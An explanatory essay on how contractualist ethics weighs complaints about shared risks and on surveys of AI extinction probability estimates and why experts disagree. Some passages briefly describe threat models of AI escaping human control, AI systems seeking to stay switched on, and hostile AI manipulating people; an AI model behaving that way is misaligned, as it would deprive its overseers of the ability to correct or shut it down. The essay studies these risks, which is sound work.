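# Whose probability estimate sets the weight of complaints against AI extinction risk in contractualist ethics

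## How contractualism weighs a risk of death that everyone shares

Contractualism is a moral theory about what people owe to one another. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On Scanlon's view an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. The main rival theory, utilitarianism, ranks acts by the total well-being they bring about. Contractualism appeals to people partly because it protects individuals whom a utilitarian might sacrifice for a larger total.

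Scanlon's theory is easiest to apply when everyone knows what an act will do. Most harmful acts carry only a risk of harm, though, and since the late 1990s contractualists have used examples such as vaccines, air traffic and trapped miners to argue about what people can object to when an act only puts them at risk. The debate also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers think that very powerful AI systems could kill every human being. Estimates of the probability run from under 1 percent to above 90 percent. If a complaint about a risk grows stronger with the probability of the harm, the complaint against building such systems could be slight or overwhelming, depending on whose estimate one uses. No one seems to have settled which estimate a contractualist should use.

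### Complaints, one person at a time

Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. It considers what objections each affected person could raise to a principle in general use, such as one that lets a city move hazardous waste after taking certain precautions. A person's own reason to reject the principle is a complaint, and its strength depends on what the principle does to that person. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that nobody can complain on behalf of a group or an impersonal value. The reasons must also be generic, which means they belong to a standpoint, such as "someone exposed to this risk", and not to the particular tastes of the person who occupies it. Loss of well-being is one ground for complaint, but there are others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a person may also object to a principle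 that distributes burdens by race, even if a random scheme would impose equally heavy burdens.

Scanlon holds that a person cannot reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it puts on them if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. So a contractualist finds the strongest single complaint against each option and picks the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

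Scanlon illustrates the method with a case that Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, calls Transmitter Room. Jones works in the transmitter room of a television station. An accident has left him suffering extremely painful electric shocks while millions of people watch a World Cup football match. Rescuers can free him only by cutting the signal for about fifteen minutes. A utilitarian who adds up the viewers' annoyance will leave Jones in pain if there are enough viewers. A contractualist compares Jones's agony with each viewer's annoyance separately and finds that no viewer has as strong a complaint as his. More viewers make no difference, because no viewer can complain about what the others miss.

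This ban on adding up small complaints has awkward results in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. When complaints are compared one at a time, the single person has the strongest, so the ban favors sparing that person over the million. Some contractualists accept this result and others relax the ban. Steuwer would allow adding when the smaller complaints are strong enough to be relevant to the larger one, which would still exclude the football viewers' complaints.

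### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will suffer. Johann Frick's case Mass Vaccination, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) borrows to criticise him, illustrates the disagreement. A virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 independently gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If doctors use Vaccine 2, about a thousand children will die, and no one can tell in advance which ones.

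On the ex ante view, complaints depend on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Every child has only a small complaint against Vaccine 2, and a much larger one against the certain paralysis of a leg under Vaccine 1. On the ex post view, complaints depend on how people fare in the possible outcomes. At least one child is practically certain to die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint outweighs anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg, so doctors should use Vaccine 1.

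Frick argues for the ex ante view by reducing the case to a single child. Rüger illustrates the argument by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. For a girl called Ann, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same calculation applies to each of the other 999,999 children, so whatever happens, the doctors can tell each child that they chose in that child's interest.

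Rahul Kumar and Aaron James also defend the ex ante view. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), James describes a dilemma. Most public policy becomes hard to justify if objections rest on actual outcomes, because most policies lead to somebody's death, but contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis if objections rest on expected outcomes. James still recommends the ex ante view and argues that it can remain distinct from cost-benefit reasoning. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting Frick. Michael Otsuka, Sophia Reibetanz Moreau and Rüger still hold the ex post view, though Rüger thinks it needs some amendment.

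Rüger's main worry is that the ex ante view makes ignorance matter too much. Suppose a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, twenty-five of them strong and one weak. A bystander must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the woman inside, or at the strong boxes, where flying glass will disfigure the other hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Everyone agrees that a contractualist should spare the woman. But if the boxes are painted so that nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected loss is about 0.38 if the villain shoots at the weak box (a one in twenty-six chance of losing 10) and about 0.48 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then favours killing the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should change the verdict, and the result is hard to defend.

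Other objections also concern the person who ends up harmed. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because everyone might expect to gain from a rule that picks a few people at random for painful medical experiments, before knowing who would be picked. Frick replies that each step in carrying out a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time, and that experimenting on people who have already been picked is not justifiable to them. More recently, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the objection that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

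### The discount and the probability in it

Ex ante contractualists usually measure a complaint about a risk with a simple rule, which Rüger states plainly: take the complaint the person would have against suffering the harm for certain, and reduce it in proportion to the improbability of the harm. In symbols,

strength of complaint = *p* × *B*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm and *B* its badness for that person. A one in a thousand risk of death gives a complaint a thousandth as strong as the complaint against certain death. If a principle could burden someone in several ways, Suikkanen explains, the person multiplies each possible burden by its likelihood and adds the products. Adding is allowed here because all the burdens fall on one person.

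The rule does not specify what sort of probability *p* is, and there are at least three candidates. An objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone knows. A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, so two people can have different credences about the same event even if neither has miscalculated. An evidential probability is the degree of confidence that a body of evidence supports, which can differ from anyone's actual confidence.

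A coin toss shows how objective chance, evidential probability and credence differ. Before a fair toss, Steuwer explains, the objective chance of heads is one half. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is settled, and one half is now how confident the onlookers should be that it is heads. An onlooker who is 90 percent sure of heads out of superstition has a credence of 0.9, but the evidential probability, given what the onlookers have seen, is still one half. Most philosophers think that when people know the objective chance of an event, their credence should match it. Contractualists disagree about which kind of probability to use when discounting complaints. Frick uses epistemic probability (the family that includes credence and evidential probability), while Steuwer gives priority to objective chance.

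### Wheel, Guns and Gas

Steuwer compares three ways of spreading the same risk, building on a series of cases by Otsuka. In these cases, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has more than one way to avert the disaster. One option will, as a side effect, cause a man in Florida called Bob Johnson to lose a leg. The alternative exposes each of forty million Californians to a one in forty million risk of death. The devices that produce the risk are indeterministic and everyone knows the odds, so objective chance and reasonable credence coincide.

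In Wheel, a roulette wheel in the sky releases one ball, which kills exactly one Californian. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one in forty million chance of firing. The chance that nobody dies is about 37 percent, while the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent, of at least two about 26 percent, and of at least three about 8 percent. In Gas, a gas drifts over California with a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing all forty million people. Otherwise it is harmless.

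| Case | Who can die | Chance that a given Californian dies | Chance that at least one Californian dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Exactly one person | 1 in 40 million | 100 percent | 1 |
| Guns | Any number, independently | 1 in 40 million | About 63 percent | 1 |
| Gas | Everyone or no one | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

An ex ante contractualist treats the cases alike. Each Californian has a complaint worth one forty-millionth of a death, which is far too little to outweigh Bob Johnson's complaint about his leg.

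An ex post contractualist needs a way to handle outcomes that may not happen. Steuwer proposes ranking the Californians in each possible outcome by how badly they fare. "The worst-off Californian" then refers to a position that different people occupy in different outcomes, and the contractualist can discount the complaint attached to that position by the probability that its occupant dies. In Wheel somebody is sure to die, so the worst-off Californian has a full complaint against death. The complaint has 63 percent of that weight in Guns and one forty-millionth of it in Gas, which is the same weight the ex ante contractualist gives the complaint of any named resident.

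The two complaints match in Gas because everyone lives or dies together. A named resident dies if and only if the gas turns toxic, and the same is true of the worst-off Californian, the second worst-off, and so on down to the last. Each of these deaths therefore has the same probability as the gas turning toxic.

Steuwer treats the match as a problem for the ex post view. Ex post contractualists often want to treat cases alike when the expected number of deaths is the same, and in all three cases that number is one. Yet if they discount complaints, they must permit the gas while forbidding the wheel. They could multiply the tiny complaint by forty million, but by the same reasoning, multiplying a viewer's annoyance by the size of the World Cup audience would justify leaving Jones on the floor.

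An ex post contractualist might answer that a risk of death, however small, differs in kind from missing some football. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could say the same, and would then have less reason to be troubled by Wheel. Steuwer also offers a counterexample. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two dying patients, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which puts a passer-by at a minute risk of death. If even minute risks of death always count, the doctor must choose the patient who needs no ambulance, and it seems strange for so small a risk to decide who lives.

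### Extinction as a shared-fate risk

Steuwer wrote about a gas, not AI, but the same structure applies. If we treat whether to go on building very powerful AI as one choice, and consider only the possibility that the result kills everyone, the risk is a shared-fate risk: either everyone exposed dies or no one does. Any particular person dies in this way if and only if the worst-off person does, so the probability of death is the same from each person's standpoint as from the worst-off person's. This holds whether the probabilities are chances, consistent credences or evidential probabilities, because each must give equal values to events that can only occur together. But the probabilities for every complaint must come from the same source, since two people with different credences will enter different numbers in the same formula.

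AI extinction risk resembles Gas closely but not perfectly. An AI disaster could kill many people and spare others, which would make it more like Guns. Many survey estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, and survivors of such a loss might fare very differently from one another. Even if everyone faces the same probability of death, their complaints are not all equally strong, because a twenty-year-old loses more years than a ninety-year-old. The burdens of halting AI may also fall unevenly. If a halt delays a medical treatment, some patients die without it while other people are hardly affected.

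Much of the disagreement between the ex ante and ex post views, however, is irrelevant to extinction. Rüger's hostages are a problem for the ex ante view because one of them is in the weak box and the others are not. The medical experiments involve a few victims and many beneficiaries, and compensation is possible only if there are survivors to pay and receive it. None of these conditions holds when everyone dies or no one does. A contractualist can therefore know how to discount a complaint about extinction while remaining undecided about Mass Vaccination.

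Population size matters less to a contractualist than to a utilitarian. With about eight billion people alive, a one percent risk of extinction means some 80 million expected deaths, a figure that is central for a utilitarian. A contractualist who keeps to the ban on adding complaints together considers eight billion separate complaints, the strongest of which is one percent as strong as a complaint against certain death. Steuwer's relaxed version of the ban allows complaints to be added together, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the complaints against it. A higher probability therefore strengthens each complaint and, if high enough, may also allow a contractualist to add them together. Steuwer also accepts that beyond some threshold of expected victims, other moral considerations can override what contractualism permits. Scanlon never meant contractualism to cover the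 whole of morality, so even if the complaints against extinction risk were weak, that would not prove that taking the risk is acceptable all things considered.

### Complaints without a discount

Some ex post contractualists would reject the formula altogether. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) describes a view on which a complaint keeps the full weight of the possible outcome, however improbable that outcome is. If a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers is pointed at someone's head, that person's complaint against a pull of the trigger is, on this view, "I will die", whereas the ex ante complaint would be "I face a one-sixth chance of death".

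Applied to AI, this view would make the forecasters' disagreement over how likely extinction is irrelevant to how complaints are weighed. A person's complaint about dying would count at full strength whether the probability of extinction was half a percent or 95 percent. The only remaining dispute would be whether extinction is possible at all, and a great deal would depend on it, because even a one in a trillion chance would count in full while an impossibility would count for nothing.

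The ex post view faces a larger problem with ordinary activities. Higher speed limits, large construction projects and air traffic will all kill someone. If flights continue, a bystander killed by a falling aircraft has a complaint against death. If they are banned, a traveller who must take the train has a complaint about a slow journey. Unless the bystander's complaint is discounted for the improbability of the death, it outweighs the traveller's, and flights have to be banned. Steuwer lists such examples as a standing challenge to the ex post view, and James makes the same point about public policy.

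Defenders of the ex post view have several answers. Reibetanz Moreau discounts complaints unless it is certain that someone will suffer the harm. This version still leaves aviation open to objection, because over the years a crash is all but certain. Complaints about AI extinction risk, however, are discounted, because extinction is not certain. Steuwer also finds the line between certain and uncertain harm arbitrary. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people is harmed. The harm seems guaranteed, but the coin could land on its edge and harm neither. That remote possibility should not change what the two people can complain about.

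Scanlon's early answer was that people may carry on a useful activity once they have taken reasonable precautions. James doubts that this is enough, because on the ex post view a complaint about an early death will normally outweigh complaints about the money and opportunities lost to further precautions. Suikkanen adopts a better answer, that useful activities also save lives. A ban on aviation would leave some people dead too, and their complaints would be as strong as the bystander's. This answer is plausible for ambulance flights but less so for holiday flights. It also gives critics of AI no special advantage. If complaints are not discounted for improbability, a patient who dies of a disease that an AI system might have cured also has a complaint at full strength.

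Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view called risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism. It leaves the complaint about the harm undiscounted and adds a separate complaint about having lived under the risk. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with someone else's head and the gun does not fire. The target is unhurt but can still object to having been put at risk. If the gun does fire, the target can object to both the death and the risk. The risk complaint grows with the seriousness and probability of the possible harm, so probability still matters on this view.

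On the hybrid view, a child in Mass Vaccination who would have been healthy under Vaccine 2 can object to Vaccine 1 because of both the paralysed leg and the risk of paralysis, which was a certainty. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to both the death and the one in a thousand risk of it. Death is worse than paralysis, but the risk under Vaccine 1 was far more serious. If the difference between the risk complaints is larger than the difference between the harm complaints, the hybrid view favours Vaccine 2, as the ex ante view does. Suikkanen thinks the same reasoning permits aviation, because a ban would also cause deaths and would expose people to a more serious risk of death.

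Suikkanen leaves open how much weight the risk complaint carries, and says that some version of the hybrid will fit whatever verdicts in such cases turn out to be right. That protects the hybrid from counterexamples, but it also means that it cannot be used to work out how much a ten percent risk of extinction adds to a complaint. Applying it to AI raises two further difficulties. First, Suikkanen understands probability as the frequency with which people living under a principle come to harm, and there is no series of past extinctions from which to calculate one. Second, it is unclear which outcome to look back from. In Mass Vaccination some deaths are practically certain, but with AI, people might look back from a world in which all went well and complain only of the risk, or they might all be dead. A hybrid contractualist who has to decide beforehand needs some way to weigh these two futures,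 and the obvious way is by their probabilities.

James Lenman goes further towards accepting the discount. He judges complaints after the event but asks whether the victim can object to what the agent did, given what the agent could know at the time. Suikkanen notes that, on this approach, improbability can reduce the complaint about the harm itself. Zameska tentatively suggests a much narrower discount, for cases in which it is uncertain whether anyone occupies a standpoint at all. If there is a one in six chance that a sealed box contains a person, the complaint against destroying the box might count for one-sixth of its full weight. The person facing the revolver and anyone now alive who is exposed to a risk from AI certainly exist, so their complaints would not be discounted, though the complaints of people who may never be born perhaps would be.

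A contractualist can therefore avoid the question of whose estimate to use only by refusing to discount complaints by their probability, which is hard to reconcile with allowing flying, building and driving. Those who do discount apply the same probability to everyone's complaint, because everyone shares the risk. On Rüger's illustrative scale, death is a loss of 10 points for a healthy person and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2. An extinction risk of half a percent gives that person a complaint worth 0.05, a small fraction of the complaint against losing the use of a leg. At 20 percent the two complaints are equal, and at 95 percent the complaint about extinction is worth 9.5, nearly as much as a complaint against certain death.

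## The estimates of AI extinction risk and why they differ

To apply the discount, a contractualist needs the probability that AI kills everyone. Researchers have asked many people for similar estimates, but seldom for that exact probability. Many surveys ask about existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, and others ask about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Some set a deadline of 2100, while others have no deadline. These differences explain part of the spread in estimates, but groups answering the same question have also differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

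### Surveys and tournaments up to 2023

The best-known figures come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 of them from October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most general asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent. A second version, about humans failing to control advanced AI, had a median of 10 percent. A third limited the general question to the next 100 years and had a median of 5 percent.

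The mean answer to the general question was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Depending on whose answer is used, even within this one survey, a complaint about the risk could have no weight or 70 percent of the weight it would have if the outcome were certain.

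The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked about extinction alone, which it defined as a human population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, brought together specialists in threats such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The experts' median is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 percent. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years was much more likely, with medians of about 2 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts.

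Participants could earn money by persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller and more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A loss of control to AI that left a large and prosperous population alive would not have counted, although it might have counted in the researcher survey.

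The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent over the eight weeks, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

If a contractualist treats these estimates as probabilities of death, each person's complaint is about 170 times as strong under the concerned group's estimate as under the sceptics'.

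### Estimates from 2026

The people who answered in 2022 and 2023 had not seen what AI systems can do now. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that in September 2026 OpenAI used thousands of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The research group behind the 2023 survey ran it again in 2024, and the results were due soon, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, posted in October 2025. More recent figures come from other groups, which mostly asked different questions.

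In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more. The respondents did not all understand disempowerment the same way. One put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

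The ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and did not ask about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median is 10 percent.

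If such a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill only slightly more than a tenth of humanity, a randomly chosen person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 percent, not 10. A complaint against building very powerful AI depends on how dangerous building it would be. Most surveys instead collect overall probabilities, which already account for the possibility that nobody builds such systems or that governments step in. The panel's two scenarios help somewhat because they show how much the experts' estimates depend on the pace of progress, although slow progress until 2030 is not the same as a decision to stop.

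By March 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025 and later revised. AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. The agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent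 judgments and may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| April–May 2023 | 11 concerned participants | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
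| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
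| November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 10% |

### The most extreme public estimates

Prominent individuals disagree even more than these medians suggest. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers it effectively zero.

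Both men have explained their reasoning on the Lex Fridman podcast, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses interviews from the show. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually and new techniques to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting advantage. He also expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block hostile AI systems' attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while the system modified itself and with no second chance after a failure.

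Yampolskiy's argument concerns control that must never fail, and over an unlimited period even a small risk can grow into near certainty. A constant risk of 1 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over a century and 99 percent after roughly 460 years. But someone alive today can complain only about the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe within their own lifetime. An estimate with no time limit may therefore be too high to use in weighing that person's complaint, even if it is correct.

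Klainerman rejects the alarm but gives no probability. He calls predictions that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He accepts that many of the recent AI-generated proofs are correct, but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts. He argues that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but that nobody has shown this improvement can continue without human direction. This is a reason to think that an intelligence explosion is not close, but the discount can't be calculated from it, because it doesn't establish whether the probability of extinction is one in a hundred or one in a million.

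### How the wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, which asked three versions of the question, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent for AI in general and 10 percent for a failure to control AI. This is puzzling because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the general case. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so a difference in outlook between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The third version added a 100-year limit to the general question, which should have lowered the answers if anything, but the median was still 5 percent.

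The phrase about disempowerment makes it hard to get a probability of extinction from the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and argues that the survey itself may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts defends the methods but concedes that the share of the 5 percent that respondents meant for literal extinction is unknown and may be low. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance. The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters a great deal to a contractualist, because people who survive a permanent loss of control have a different and possibly much weaker complaint than people who die.

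Thresholds for harm have a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late 2025 study in which 272 international experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought that if AI development went on as usual, 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so these estimates have almost no bearing on the probability of human extinction.

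The format of the answer may affect estimates even more than the event being estimated. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the researchers gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. If specialists reacted in the same way, published estimates would be as high as they are largely because specialists were asked for percentages.

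AI Impacts doubts that the median estimate of 5 percent is the result of carelessness. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought less, whereas one would expect reflection to lower careless estimates. These are good reasons to take the median seriously, but they are less reassuring about the low end, where an answer of 0 or 1 percent could stand for almost any small probability. A complaint based on a risk of one in a hundred would be ten thousand times as strong as one based on a risk of one in a million.

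In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3 percent of 3,718 answers named existential risk when researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. This is consistent with the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5 percent, because a person can think extinction is that likely and still worry more about how people misuse AI today. The median therefore need not mean that the typical researcher is preoccupied with extinction.

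### Who gets asked

The people at the February 2026 summit work on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is tiny. Their median estimate of 25 percent fairly represents this community's views but is a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believe.

Selection also complicates the comparison between experts and superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. In the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found its concerned participants through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. This made sense for a study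 of disagreement, but it means that the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent is between two chosen groups and is weak evidence of how many people hold each view.

Estimates can be much higher when respondents are people who chose to attend an event about the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard University talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by Soares, who co-wrote it. The median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent before the talk and 60 to 80 percent afterwards. The question came from the 2023 researcher survey, but the organisers told people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded, which may also have raised the answers.

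Grace and colleagues tried harder to avoid such effects. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress and paid people to take part. About 15 percent responded. To check whether worried researchers had inflated the result, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and their median was also 5 percent. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher medians, so a more representative sample might have produced slightly higher figures. Selection therefore does not seem to account for the 5 percent median, and it does not explain why people who accepted the same invitation gave answers from 0 to 100 percent.

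### Starting assumptions and standards of evidence

In the 2023 study, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar median probabilities, 90 percent and 88 percent respectively, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond to the danger.

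These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a species as numerous and widespread as ours is unlikely to go extinct quickly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. The first comparison is less reassuring if AI speeds up change, and the second is weakened by the fact that people design AI systems and can test them first, whereas those mammals could do neither with humans. Someone who starts from one comparison will need a lot of evidence to reach the estimate that the other suggests.

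The concerned participants were also readier to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. Two people can draw very different estimates from an argument of this kind, even if neither finds any single step absurd. Suppose that extinction requires five things to happen, each of which depends on the ones before. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance arrives at about 33 percent, while someone who gives each step 30 percent arrives at about 0.24 percent, which is more than a hundred times lower.

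Unfamiliarity with the arguments may also make people sceptical, but this is less clear. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Among all the experts, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Academics were much more inclined than safety researchers to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

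Field suggests that better explanations would help. But only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Other evidence suggests that familiarity matters less than Field supposes. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. In the Harvard audience, familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk. After it, 60 percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the project but barely changed their estimates.

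Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what podcast guests said about AI into individual premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where they disagree. About 40 percent of the basic disagreements concerned causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could restrain a dangerous one. Another 26 percent concerned forecasts, such as how quickly capabilities will grow. Only 19 percent concerned present facts, and 11 percent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Still, the result suggests that the two sides differ mainly over *p*, the probability in the contractualist's formula, and much less over *B*, the badness of the harm.

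### Why debate has not settled the matter

Participants in the 2022 tournament may have disagreed only because they had not listened to one another. They mostly exchanged written comments with anonymous team-mates, and several later said that the format made it hard to examine one another's assumptions, or that they had lost motivation. Poor listening does not explain the disagreement in the 2023 study well, because participants spoke by video and could summarise the opposing arguments well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly describe how forecasters of AI progress who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

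People can understand an argument perfectly and still resist it out of pride, loyalty or wishful thinking, so one or both sides may be unreasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute raises the possibility that factors unrelated to evidence helped sustain the disagreement. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks the likelier explanation is that peers who changed their minds would probably have learned something new, which can make following them sensible. But following peers can also keep a whole group in error.

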